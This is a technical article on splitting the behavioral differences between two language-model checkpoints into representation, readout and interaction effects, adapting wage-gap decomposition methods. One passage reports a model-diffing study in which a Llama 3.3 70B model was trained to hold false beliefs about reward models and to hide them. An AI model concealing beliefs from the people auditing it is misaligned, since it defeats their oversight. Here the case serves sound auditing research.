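# Decomposing Behavioral Differences Between Two Model Checkpoints into Their Internal Causes

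## The question, and the wage-gap method it borrows

Decomposing a behavioral difference between two checkpoints means splitting the gap between their outputs into parts and assigning each part to a change inside the network. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers save checkpoints at intervals during pretraining, when a language model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text, and again after fine-tuning, the shorter training on narrower data that fits the model to a task or makes it an assistant. Two checkpoints of the same network often respond differently to the same prompt. This section calls the earlier checkpoint A and the later one B.

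The gap between A and B can come from a change in the network's representation, which is what it computes from the prompt, or in its readout, which is how it turns that representation into an output. Training usually changes both, and some of the gap may appear only because both changed together. Demographers first used the arithmetic for separating these parts seventy years ago, on death rates, and economists made it famous by applying it to wages.

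### From a prompt to a score

The prompt "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", since the subject is "keys", but the nearest noun is singular and can lead a language model to choose "is". The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer of the network then computes a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers, for every position in the prompt. As Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread*, the state at one position can draw on the states at earlier positions but never on later ones, and the answer comes from the state at the last position after the final layer. That hidden state, at "cabinet", therefore has to encode that the subject, three words back, was plural.

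What remains is a multiplication. The last weight matrix of the model, the output matrix (or unembedding), has one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary, and each row is as long as the hidden state. Multiplying the hidden state $h$ by the row $w_v$, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives the score of token $v$, its logit:

$$\ell_v = h \cdot w_v$$

A fixed function then converts all the logits into probabilities. For the cabinet prompt, the useful number is the logit margin, which is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". When the margin is positive, the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is".

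*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) ran this prompt through an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B, a public model with about a billion weights. The checkpoint came from step 1,000 of pretraining, less than one percent of the way through. With the checkpoint's own output matrix, "is" scored higher than "are". Multiplying the same hidden state by the finished model's output matrix made "are" score higher.

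One prompt with two possible answers is weak evidence, because random guessing would be right half the time. But He and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect from the hidden states of Pythia-1B and a larger Pythia model whether the subject was singular or plural. The probes could detect this before the models' outputs reflected it. Anyone using the outputs to date when the models learned subject–verb agreement would therefore pick too late a date, and would attribute to the whole network a change that happened partly in its last matrix.

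### Why the output alone is ambiguous

The same ambiguity arises when a model stops doing something. Suppose a model can write English and French, but stops producing French after a developer fine-tunes it on English only. The model may have lost its representation of French, or it may still have the representation but no longer use it to produce French words.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model from scratch on passages in French or a second language, then fine-tuned it on data without French. The rate of French output collapsed well before step 100. To test whether the model could still encode what French sentences meant, the paper compared its hidden states for coherent French sentences with those for the same sentences with the tokens shuffled. If the model had lost that ability, the two sets should look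 alike, but they began to converge only after about step 100. Until then, the model recovered its French immediately when French was returned to the training data, but afterwards its ability to relearn dropped significantly. So a checkpoint from just before step 100 and one from long after it both fail to write French, but for different reasons.

Their main experiment uses an artificial grammar, so the experimenters know exactly what the model ought to represent. The grammar builds each sequence as a tree in which every symbol expands into a pair of lower-level symbols. Each symbol has several interchangeable expansions, like synonyms. In one version each symbol had six, and the fine-tuning data left out three. Fine-tuning reduced the share of these deleted expansions in the model's output from one half to nearly zero at every level of the tree. Yet replacing a permitted expansion in the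 prompt with a deleted one barely changed the hidden state, and the model could still use a context full of deleted expansions to predict what came next. This ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

Luo and colleagues trace the two speeds to two kinds of movement in the weights. With the optimizer they used, each update has a size of roughly the learning rate $\eta$. If successive updates point the same way, the weights move by about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps, so the number of steps needed to cover a given distance is proportional to $1/\eta$. If the updates are noise, they partly cancel, the distance grows only as $\eta\sqrt{t}$, and the number of steps is proportional to $1/\eta^2$. Across three learning rates, the time for the deleted expansions to disappear from the output scaled as $1/\eta$, and the time for their representation to be lost scaled as $1/\eta^2$.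 Training on the data directly drove the suppression, while the forgetting was a side effect of random drift. When they changed the training objective so that it stopped pushing a token's probability down once the token was unlikely enough, the representation decayed on the same schedule.

It is less certain how far this extends to large models. Two open code-writing models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, showed a similar separation only in limited cases.

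These measurements show that information survived, but not that the output matrix caused the change in behavior. A hidden state could keep everything the model encoded about French and still shift in a direction that lowers the score of every French word. That shift would be a change in representation, and a probe for French would miss it. Determining how much a change in the hidden state contributed to the output requires a calculation, not just a test of whether the information is present.

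Training can also improve a model's behavior without teaching it much that is new. Laubrock tested whether models could judge the truth of statements containing a negation. Probes recovered the truth at or near ceiling in every model, including several pretrained ones whose answers made no use of it, and post-training corrected the answers. From test scores alone, this would have looked like the models learning to understand negation. For the same reason, two training methods with similar scores may have changed the model in different ways. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) makes this point formally. It separates where in the hidden states a behavior is represented, how strongly a given state falls in that place, and how the behavior is read out from there, and derives that training could change the score through any of the three.

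### Kitagawa, Oaxaca and Blinder

Demographers had met this problem with death rates. One town may have a higher death rate than another because its people are older, or because people of the same age die more often there. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a method for dividing the difference between the two. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out her formulas. Let $s_k$ be the share of a town's people in age group $k$ and $r_k$ the death rate in that group. Then the difference between towns A and B is

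$$R_B - R_A = \sum_k (s_{kB}-s_{kA})\,\frac{r_{kA}+r_{kB}}{2} \;+\; \sum_k (r_{kB}-r_{kA})\,\frac{s_{kA}+s_{kB}}{2}$$

The first sum is the part due to the towns' composition, and the second is the part due to their rates. Each sum weights the differences in one quantity by the average of the two towns' values for the other. Kitagawa also gave a version with a third component for the interaction of composition and rates.

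Eighteen years later, two economists arrived at nearly the same idea without knowing of her paper. Oaxaca (1973), in *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets*, estimated how much discrimination women faced in the United States, and Alan Blinder published a very similar method the same year. Both used regressions, which fit a worker's wage as a sum of traits, each multiplied by a coefficient, so they could handle traits like years of experience that do not fall into a few categories. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that Kitagawa's method is a special case of theirs, giving identical results when the outcome is yes-or-no, all the traits are categories, and the regression is an ordinary linear one.

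The wage version is easiest to follow with a single trait. Let $x$ be a group's average years of schooling and $w$ the pay that each year of schooling earns that group, and ignore any base wage that people get regardless of schooling. The average wage is $xw$, and the gap is $x_B w_B - x_A w_A$. Group B may earn more because it has more schooling, or because each year of its schooling pays better. To separate these, add and subtract $x_B w_A$:

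$$x_B w_B - x_A w_A = (x_B - x_A)\,w_A + x_B\,(w_B - w_A)$$

The first term of this two-part formula is the value of B's extra schooling at A's rate of pay. The second is what B gains from being paid at a higher rate for all its schooling.

Everything turns on the quantity in the middle, $x_B w_A$, which is a wage that nobody earns: the schooling of one group at the pay of the other. Oaxaca (2009), in *The Econometrics of Wage Decompositions*, a set of lecture notes, describes the corresponding quantity as the average wage women would get in a market without discrimination, on the assumption that the men's pay scale is the right one. With the women's scale as the standard, the middle quantity is the other mixture, $x_A w_B$, and the formula becomes

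$$x_B w_B - x_A w_A = (x_B - x_A)\,w_B + x_A\,(w_B - w_A)$$

Both are correct and add up to the whole gap, but they generally assign different amounts to schooling and to pay. Economists have argued for decades over which group should be the reference.

One example in the lecture notes is the salary gap between men and women who were full-time professors at American colleges and universities. The gap was 26.6 log points, a unit close to a percentage when gaps are small. With the men's pay scale as the standard, differences in average qualifications (experience, seniority, degrees, publications, field and so on) accounted for 17.6 points. The other 9.0 came from differences in pay for the same qualifications, and this is the notes' estimate of discrimination. However, Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, points out that this unexplained part also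 includes the effect of any unmeasured trait that differs between the groups.

Jann also gives the three-part formula, which keeps A's values as the starting point for both changes. In the present notation, with the gap running from A to B, it is

$$x_B w_B - x_A w_A = \underbrace{(x_B - x_A)\,w_A}_{\text{schooling}} + \underbrace{x_A\,(w_B - w_A)}_{\text{pay per year}} + \underbrace{(x_B - x_A)(w_B - w_A)}_{\text{interaction}}$$

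The first term is how much A's average wage would rise if A had B's schooling and kept its own pay scale. The second is how much it would rise if A had B's pay scale and kept its own schooling. The interaction is the extra years of schooling times the extra pay for each year, so it is zero unless the groups differ in both. The two-part formulas still include the interaction. The one that uses A's pay scale as the standard counts it as part of the pay difference, and the one that uses B's counts it as part of the schooling difference. Kitagawa's averages split it equally between the two.

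Jann calls the first two terms the endowments effect and the coefficients effect, while Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo (2010), in *Decomposition Methods in Economics*, call them the composition effect and the wage structure effect. The method has also long been used outside labor economics. *Decomposing mental health inequities* applies it to ethnic and gender gaps in mental health in the UK, where the two parts are the difference in people's exposure to social conditions and the difference in how strongly those conditions are associated with their health.

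### From schooling to features

In a network, the representation corresponds to schooling and the readout corresponds to pay per year of schooling. The representation is the hidden state, and the readout is the output matrix, which sets how much each unit of the hidden state contributes to the output. The endowment (or composition) effect becomes the representation effect, and the coefficient (or structure) effect becomes the readout effect.

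Suppose the hidden state contains a feature, meaning a property that the network encodes as an amount along some direction, such as how strongly the subject is plural. Over a set of prompts the feature averages 2 in checkpoint A and 3 in checkpoint B. Its readout weight, the amount that one unit of the feature adds to the logit margin, is 1 in A and 2 in B. Within a checkpoint the weight is the same for every prompt, so the feature's average contribution to the margin is simply its average times its weight. There are four ways to pair them:

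| | Readout weight of A (1) | Readout weight of B (2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature of A (2)** | 2 | 4 |
| **Feature of B (3)** | 3 | 6 |

The two real checkpoints, A and B, have margins of 2 and 6, a gap of 4. Changing only the feature raises A's margin from 2 to 3, a representation effect of 1. Changing only the weight raises it from 2 to 4, a readout effect of 2. Together, these two effects would give B a margin of 5. The remaining 1 is the interaction, which is the extra unit of the feature multiplied by the extra unit of weight. A two-part decomposition splits the same gap into 1 for representation and 3 for readout if it uses A's weight as the standard, or 2 for each if it uses B's.

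The parts can have opposite signs, and then the visible gap is a poor measure of how much has changed. If the feature rises from 2 to 4 while its weight falls from 2 to 1, the margin is 4 in both checkpoints. Comparing outputs would show no difference, even though the representation effect is 4, the readout effect is −2 and the interaction is −2.

A real hidden state has many entries, and the formula covers them all at once. He and colleagues split the change in a token's logit between two checkpoints in this way. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the hidden states of the two checkpoints, and $w_A$ and $w_B$ the token's rows in their output matrices. Then

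$$h_B \cdot w_B - h_A \cdot w_A = (h_B - h_A)\cdot w_A + h_A\cdot(w_B - w_A) + (h_B - h_A)\cdot(w_B - w_A)$$

This formula matches the three-part wage formula term for term, except that it sums over the entries of the hidden state where the wage example had one product. It is an identity, so the three terms add up exactly to the change in the logit. For the logit margin between "are" and "is", we replace each checkpoint's row with the difference between its rows for the two words.

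Nothing in the method requires the readout to be a list of weights. The boundary between representation and readout can also lie deeper in the network, in which case the readout consists of several layers and the output is no longer a plain product. Koh (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups*, treats the general case for statisticians. Each group has some function $f$, of any form, that turns traits $X$ into an expected outcome. One computes the average of $f_A(X_A)$ and $f_B(X_B)$ and also the two mixtures, $f_A(X_B)$ and $f_B(X_A)$. With the bars standing for averages, the three parts are then

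$$\overline{f_A(X_B)} - \overline{f_A(X_A)}, \qquad \overline{f_B(X_A)} - \overline{f_A(X_A)}, \qquad \overline{f_B(X_B)} - \overline{f_A(X_B)} - \overline{f_B(X_A)} + \overline{f_A(X_A)}$$

for representation, readout and interaction. With the numbers in the table these are again 1, 2 and 1. Koh prefers to report two parts, averaging over the two possible orders of the changes, which for two causes shares the interaction equally. With more causes than two, a cause's share can depend on the order in which one makes the changes.

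### A mixed case that can be run

The largest difference between the two settings is that an economist can never observe the 3 and the 4 in the table. No one pays women on the men's scale for a study, so the economist fits a regression to each group and multiplies one group's traits by the other's coefficients. The result is affected by errors in the regression and by whatever the survey left out. Models more flexible than a straight line, of the kind Koh allows, reduce the regression errors, but the mixed case is still a prediction.

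With two checkpoints, a researcher can run the counterfactual directly. They feed the prompt to B, take the final hidden state, and multiply it by A's output matrix. This measures the output of a hybrid model with B's representation and A's readout. He et al. call this a readout swap. The cabinet prompt was an example, combining the early checkpoint's hidden state with the late checkpoint's output matrix. Only the prompts are sampled, and the researcher reads the weights from the checkpoint instead of estimating them. Unmeasured traits can't interfere either, because the logits depend only on the final hidden state and the output matrix.

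Some of the economists' worries carry over. Fortin and colleagues give the example of asking what wages would be without unions. Today's non-union wage is the wrong comparison, because abolishing unions would probably change that wage too. A hybrid model has a similar weakness. Hidden states and the output matrix adapt to each other during training, but A's matrix never adapted to B's hidden states. The hybrid's score is exact, but it may come from a combination that training would never have produced, which is a reason to doubt what it reveals about either checkpoint.

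Fortin and colleagues also warn that a decomposition measures how much each factor contributes without necessarily explaining the mechanism behind it. In a network the swap is a real intervention, so we can say that replacing A's output matrix with B's causes the margin to go from 2 to 4. But we can't tell from the four numbers why training doubled the weight.

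## Choosing the behavior and the scale of measurement

The measure for the cabinet prompt was easy to choose because English grammar supplies the two candidate words. Usually, though, nobody knows beforehand what a round of training changed, so the researcher first has to find a behavior on which A and B differ, and then express it as a number they can compute for A, B and their hybrids.

### Finding a difference

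One place to look is the logits. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run a base model and its fine-tuned version on ordinary web text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each position they subtract the base model's logit from the fine-tuned model's, for every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell_B^v(x) - \ell_A^v(x)$$

Here $x$ is the text up to that position. They list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, then rank tokens by how many of these lists include them. One model had learned false facts about baking, such as that cakes need frozen butter. Its logits for tokens like "Frozen" and "Technique" rose even when the text was not about baking.

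A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 false beliefs about reward models, the networks that score a model's outputs during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. "Chocolate" was still among the 100 tokens that rose most at 12.5% of positions, and the final list contained tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. The choice of text also mattered. One belief was about color words in Spanish responses, and color words came up only when Kocher and colleagues switched to Spanish or multilingual text.

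A single list mixes everything the model learned. To separate the topics, they also arrange the logit increases in a table, with a row for each position and a column for each token, and approximate it by the product of two much smaller tables with no negative entries. This groups tokens whose logits rise in the same contexts. For a model with false beliefs about cakes and code comments, one group held baking words in English and Chinese, another held mostly programming words, and a third held fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

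The method needs two models with the same tokenizer, which two checkpoints of one network normally have. The quantity $\Delta^v$ is the one that He and colleagues split into three terms. But the method finds subjects, not behaviors. "Kotlin", a programming language, ranked fifth on the list for the 70B model, and a reader could not tell from the word alone that the belief concerned one particular feature of Kotlin code.

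Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compare two methods that analyze the models' responses instead in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They gave each pair of models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of responses, a clustering program groups similar ones, and the language model turns each group into a one-sentence hypothesis. The feature-based method feeds the responses to a separate model with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into features people can often interpret. It then selects the features active more often on one model's responses than on the other's. To test the hypotheses, a language-model judge compared responses to 500 new prompts without being told which model each hypothesis referred to.

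The two methods did about equally well. On two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both detected that the newer one used more tables, though the feature-based method reported this as more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count confirmed that the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. On a model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, both found the harmful advice, but only the simpler method detected that the average response had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

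Both methods failed on a model trained to assume that its user is a woman. The assumption shows when someone asks what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to bring it out, and even on those it was rare. A decomposition on the same prompts would have had almost no behavioral difference to divide among causes. The harmful advice was nearly as easy to miss, since the simpler method's hypothesis about it applied to only 3.4% of the test prompts. A decomposition should therefore use prompts on which the behavior appears, and anyone reporting the result should say how they chose the prompts.

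Kempf and colleagues also show how a single score can mislead. Let $f$ be the share of prompts on which a hypothesis applies, and $a$ the share of those on which it points to the right model. Earlier work used a score that equals $f(2a-1)$. This score is 0.1 both for a hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right, and for one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time.

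### Candidate measures

A behavior such as "gives harmful advice" has to be expressed as a number before it can be measured. The usual way is to pick a position in the text and compare how likely two possible next tokens are, one for each behavior. For a yes-or-no question, the tokens are "yes" and "no". When the choice is less obvious, *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) uses the first token on which the two checkpoints disagree. For behavior that takes more than a word to show, one can fix two continuations and take the difference between their log-probabilities, as Zhou does with continuations of up to eight tokens.

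| Measure | Does a change have a sign? | What it can show | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Logit margin** | Yes | Preference between two tokens, even when the answer stays the same | Which of the two logits moved, and whether either token is likely |
| **Log-probability** | Yes | Proportional change in one token's probability | Gains once the token is nearly certain, and which rivals moved |
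| **Probability** | Yes | How often sampling would produce the token | Large shifts in the logits near 0 and 1 |
| **Accuracy** | Yes | How often the top answer is right | Any shift that does not change the top answer |
| **KL divergence** | No | Change anywhere in the output | Whether the change favors the behavior, or concerns it at all |

The first three are closely related. The log-probability of a token is its logit minus a term that depends on every logit in the vocabulary:

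$$\log p_v = \ell_v - \log \sum_u e^{\ell_u}$$

Two tokens at the same position have the same log normalizer, so subtracting one log-probability from the other cancels it and leaves the logit margin. A change that shifts both logits equally therefore doesn't affect the margin, but it can affect each token's log-probability.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) compare these measures for experiments that replace hidden states in one run with those from another. They trust the logit difference most, because a component that adds 1 to it does so regardless of what the rest of the network contributes. But they estimate that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value.

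The scale of measurement can change the findings. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, and the last token of the subject appeared more important when they measured probability than when they measured the logit difference. They also argue that probability can miss components that work against an answer, because a probability already close to zero has little room to fall.

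The margin can mislead, especially for hybrids. Suppose A favors "is" by 3 logits, and a hybrid's parts fit together so badly that it scores all words about equally. Its margin is then about 0, which looks like progress toward "are". Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this and advise checking the two logits separately. The check mattered in an experiment where Zhou fine-tuned two copies of a model to give identical responses, one to ordinary instructions and the other to made-up codes. Zhou then compared how strongly the late layers depended on the early ones. For Qwen3-4B, the two copies differed by 5.56 logits on the margin but by only 2.15 on the target token's own logit, so more than half of the result came from the comparison token. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were nearly equal, at 4.18 and 4.13. But a single logit can't replace the margin, because adding the same number to every logit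 leaves the output unchanged.

KL divergence compares whole distributions. With $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the probabilities that the two checkpoints give each token, it is

$$D(p_A \,\|\, p_B) = \sum_v p_A(v)\,\log\frac{p_A(v)}{p_B(v)}$$

The divergence is never negative. If A gives "are" and "is" a probability of one half each, the divergence is 0.43 whether B raises "are" to 0.881 or lowers it to 0.119. It is useful for finding disagreements: Kempf and colleagues used a version of it to find the tokens where two models' paths fork, though most of the forks were differences in formatting.

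### The same prompt for both checkpoints

Both checkpoints must receive the same tokens in the same order. The usual way to break this rule is with a chat template, the fixed text and markers that tell an assistant model which words are the user's and which are its own. An assistant normally gets the template and a base model doesn't, so it seems natural to test each in its usual format. Write $x$ for the plain prompt and $x'$ for the prompt inside the template. The difference between the hidden states is then

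$$h_B(x') - h_A(x) = \big[h_B(x') - h_B(x)\big] + \big[h_B(x) - h_A(x)\big]$$

Only the second bracket comes from training. The first is the effect of the template on B, and it would be there even if A and B had identical weights. A decomposition would then yield a representation effect between a model and itself. The wording around a text also matters. In Laubrock's study of authorship judgments, the hidden states at the instruction alone accounted for part of the difference between checkpoints.

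Zhou gives both models the raw prompt, without a chat template. This guarantees the same tokens at the same positions, so every hidden state in one model has a counterpart in the other. Zhou acknowledges that people don't use chat models this way. A researcher studying chat behavior can apply the template for both checkpoints, then repeat the test without it to see how much the result depends on the format.

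The prompt can also affect the measure. In the experiment with the codes, Zhou first used the base model's most probable wrong token as the comparison, chosen separately for each version of the prompt. The ordinary instruction and the code gave the same token in only 2 of 468 cases, so the two margins measured different things. Zhou then switched to a comparison token chosen from one shared prompt.

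### Interaction depends on the scale

Suppose B's representation alone adds 2 to A's logit margin, B's readout alone adds 2, and both together add 4. On the margin the effects simply add up. If only the two candidate tokens matter, a margin of $m$ corresponds to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$:

| | Logit margin | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.500 |
| **B's representation, A's readout** | 2 | 0.881 |
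| **A's representation, B's readout** | 2 | 0.881 |
| **B** | 4 | 0.982 |
| **Interaction** | 0 | −0.280 |

Measured in probabilities, the interaction (B's value minus the two hybrids' values plus A's) is 0.982 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.500, or about −0.28. Either change alone raises the probability by 38 points, but adding the second raises it by only 10 more, because the curve flattens near 1.

The sign of the interaction in probability depends on the starting point. If A's margin were −4 instead of 0, the same two changes would raise the probability from 0.018 to 0.119 separately and to 0.500 together, an interaction of +0.28. The effect of scale is more extreme with accuracy. If the margin is −3 for A, −1 with either change alone, and 1 for B, the interaction on the margin is again zero, but only B gets the answer right. Measured by accuracy, neither change has an effect alone, and the interaction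 accounts for the whole gap.

All of these numbers are correct. In the last example, a user would see no improvement until both changes were in place, but that doesn't show that the new representation and the new readout had adapted to each other. When the readout is just the output matrix, an interaction on the logit scale comes only from the product of the change in the hidden state and the change in the weights. On the probability scale, the curve that converts logits to probabilities adds another interaction. At least for a single prompt in the two-token case, a hybrid with a higher margin than A also has a higher probability, so switching scales can't reverse the direction of a change.

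Sometimes an interaction appears on more than one scale. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, Zhou measured an average interaction between early and late layers of 1.68 logits. When Zhou counted only how often the instruction-tuned model's token came out on top, the interaction was 30.9 percentage points. The flattening of probabilities near 1 can't explain the first figure, because it is measured in logits. The second figure means the effect was large enough to change which token the models would pick.

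### What economists do with yes-or-no outcomes

When an outcome has only two values, such as whether someone has a computer at home, economists usually fit a logistic regression, which uses the formula above to turn the weighted sum of a person's traits into a probability. The wage formula doesn't work for these outcomes because it uses group averages. Giesecke and Jann (2024) explain in *Decomposition Methods in the Social Sciences* that putting the average traits through a curve does not give the average outcome. The same is true of prompts. Two prompts with margins of 0 and 4 have an average margin of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.881, but their average probability is 0.741.

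*An Extension of the Blinder-Oaxaca Decomposition Technique to Logit and Probit Models* (Fairlie, 2006) solves this by calculating a probability for each person and then averaging. Koh's formula for a general function $f$ works the same way, and here $f$ includes the curve.

Ignoring the curve is sometimes harmless. In Fairlie's data from 2000, about 73% of white Americans and 43% of Black Americans had a home computer. Linear regression gave nearly the same decomposition as logistic regression because the curve is almost straight in that range. But in a study of why people leave self-employment, differences in wealth explained 11.1% of the racial gap in the logistic model and 114.4% in the linear one. White people in the data had about seven times the assets of Black people, and the linear model keeps adding to the effect of wealth where the curve levels off.

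Dividing the explained part among individual traits is harder, because on a curve the effect of one trait depends on the others. Fairlie switches the traits from one group's values to the other's one at a time, so the result can depend on the order. *Decomposing Differences in the First Moment* (Yun, 2003) avoids this by calculating each trait's share before the curve is applied and using those shares to divide the total afterward. Giesecke and Jann caution that this approximation may be poor when the groups are far apart or the curve bends sharply, and they see no best way to divide the explained part.

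For checkpoints, we should also compute the probability for each prompt and each hybrid before averaging. We don't need to choose between a linear and a logistic model, because running the network gives the curve. The 114% error could still occur if we skipped the hybrids and multiplied each change in the logits by a fixed number of percentage points.

### A rule for choosing

To measure what changed inside the network, the logit margin between two tokens that stand for the two behaviors works best, and the tokens and prompts should be fixed before running any hybrid. Probability is a better measure of what users will see, or accuracy when only the top answer counts. KL divergence is better kept for checking whether anything besides the two tokens also changed.

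An analysis should report both the margin and the probability whenever its conclusion rests on the interaction, or when any of the four combinations has a probability near 0 or 1. If an interaction appears only in the probabilities, the curve that converts margins to probabilities is enough to explain it, so the interaction is not evidence that the representation and the readout depend on each other.

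## Running all four combinations of two checkpoints

After fixing the measure and the prompts, the researcher runs the two real models and the two hybrids on every prompt. Let $Y_{BA}$ be the logit margin when checkpoint B computes the representation and checkpoint A computes the readout from it. The four runs are A-A, A-B, B-A and B-B, with the source of the representation listed first. A hybrid takes only one multiplication when the boundary is at the output matrix, but it is easier to get wrong when the boundary is between two layers in the middle of the network.

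### The procedure

Zhou used a boundary of this second kind to compare base models with their fine-tuned versions. The steps are:

1. Choose the boundary before looking at any results.
2. Run A and B on the same tokens, and save the hidden states at the boundary for every position.
3. Feed A's states into A's later layers and into B's, then do the same with B's states.
4. Make the later layers compute their own attention keys and values from the states they receive.
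5. If the question is only about the layers, use one checkpoint's final normalization and output matrix in all four runs.
6. Insert a checkpoint's own states back into it, and confirm that the logits do not change.
7. Compute the interaction for each prompt, and resample whole prompts to find how uncertain the average is.

Each attention layer turns the hidden state at every position into a key and a value. The key helps determine how much later positions draw on that position, and the value is the information they get from it. Models normally cache both to avoid recomputing them for every new word. If the researcher replaced the boundary states but kept an old cache, the later layers would still use keys and values from the original run. *KVShareArena* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) points out that different weights produce different keys and values from the same text, even when the architecture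 and tokenizer match.

A KV cache can transfer a lot of behavior from one checkpoint to another. Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026), in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, a model without post-training, to look up a value in a long list of records and return only that value. It typically restated the question and scored 0%. They then gave it the cache that the post-trained Flash model had computed from the same records and instruction. With its own weights unchanged, the base model got 91% right on prompts of about 2,000 tokens. In a four-way comparison, a leftover cache could make one checkpoint's layers appear responsible for effects that came from the other's. To avoid this, Zhou replaces the states at all positions and reruns the later layers on the whole sequence.

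The final normalization rescales the last hidden state before the output matrix turns it into logits. If these two parts changed along with the later layers, their effect would be mixed up with the effect of the layers. For the main results, Zhou used the tuned checkpoint's versions in all four runs. Using the base checkpoint's versions instead changed the average interaction only from 1.680 to 1.704 logits. Because A-A has B's output matrix in the main results, it isn't exactly model A, so a researcher who wants to explain the gap that users see would need to swap these parts together with the layers.

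The sixth step catches programming errors, such as an off-by-one layer index or states saved at the wrong point. In Zhou's tests the logits were identical, which shows that the insertion works but not that a hybrid is a sensible network.

To resample, the researcher draws prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, recomputes the average interaction, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of these averages gives the confidence interval. Each draw keeps a prompt's four margins together, because they are all affected by how easy or hard that prompt is. Multiple positions from the same prompt also stay together, because they are not independent. The interval accounts for random variation in the choice of prompts but not in the choice of models.

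### The interaction as a difference in differences

The interaction from the wage formula now becomes

$$I = (Y_{BB} - Y_{BA}) - (Y_{AB} - Y_{AA})$$

The first bracket is how much more B's later layers add to the margin than A's when both receive B's representation. The second is the same difference when both receive A's representation. For the feature whose four margins were 2, 4, 3 and 6, the result is (6 − 3) − (4 − 2) = 1, as before.

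A positive interaction means that changing the later layers from A's to B's increases the measured behavior more when the earlier layers are B's than when they are A's. If the interaction is zero, the increase is the same with either set of earlier layers, so the effects of the two changes add up. If it is negative, the increase is smaller with B's earlier layers. This would happen, for example, if the two changes had overlapping effects, so that the second added less once the first was in place.

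Zhou calls $I$ the "upstream-dependence interaction" because the study is about whether the later layers depend on what comes before them. But the formula is symmetric between the earlier and later layers, so $I$ could also be called downstream dependence. It can be rearranged as $(Y_{BB} - Y_{AB}) - (Y_{BA} - Y_{AA})$, which is how much more the new representation increases $Y$ with B's later layers than with A's.

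A positive interaction can also occur because the hybrids malfunction, which lowers both mixed margins. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found strong incompatibility between pretrained speech models and checkpoints from the first few steps of fine-tuning.

### Five base and instruction-tuned pairs

Zhou ran the comparison on five base models and their instruction-tuned versions, using 600 prompts. Half the prompts were open conversation, a quarter were formatting instructions, and a quarter were about safety. Both models in a pair continued each prompt with their most probable token at every step until their tokens first differed. Zhou used the tuned model's token at that point as the target and the base model's as the comparison token.

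Swapping in the tuned later layers raised the margin by 0.759 logits after the base model's state and by 2.439 after the tuned model's. The interaction is the difference, 1.680, with a 95% interval from 1.603 to 1.757. It was positive in every pair:

| Model pair | Later layers swapped | Interaction (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | last 13 of 32 | 1.253 |
| **Qwen2.5 32B** | last 26 of 64 | 1.302 |
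| **Qwen3 4B** | last 14 of 36 | 1.464 |
| **OLMo 2 7B** | last 13 of 32 | 1.847 |
| **Mistral 7B** | last 13 of 32 | 2.534 |

So the tuned later layers have less than a third as much effect when they receive the base model's state as they do inside their own model. The three averages don't include the effect of changing only the earlier layers, so they are not shares of the whole gap between the models.

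After the base state, the swap changed the most probable token in 48.6% of cases, but it made the tuned model's token the most probable in only 22.3%. More than half of the changes therefore led to a third token or back to the base model's token. After the tuned state, the figures were 52.9% and 51.3%. These two are close, as expected, because B-B is the tuned model with its own output matrix, and the target is by definition that model's most probable token.

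Zhou also tested whether that one token affects the rest of the answer. On school-level math problems, Zhou made the tuned model write either its own token or the base model's at the first disagreement about content, then let it finish. Llama's instruction-tuned version answered 74.9% of problems correctly with its own token and 71.7% with the base model's. Tulu 3, another tuned version of Llama, answered 80.9% and 78.4% correctly. These results show that a single token can affect accuracy, but they don't show how a hybrid would perform if it wrote a whole answer, because the runs used only the ordinary tuned models.

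The results also depend on the mix of prompts. In a separate run on 5,889 disagreements, mostly from factual and math questions, the tuned later layers lowered the margin by 1.176 logits after the base state. The interaction was 1.812, so the same swap must have raised the margin by about 0.64 after the tuned state. On these questions, someone who tested the later layers only after the base state would have concluded that instruction tuning made those layers work against the tuned model's own answers.

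### Descendants of one base model

Fine-tuning can change the later layers substantially and still leave them working about as well on the base model's state as on the fine-tuned model's. This happened in OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on math. On math prompts, its later layers raised the margin by 3.430 logits when run on the base model's state and by 3.275 when run on OpenMath2's own. The interaction was −0.154, with an interval from −0.450 to 0.128 that includes zero.

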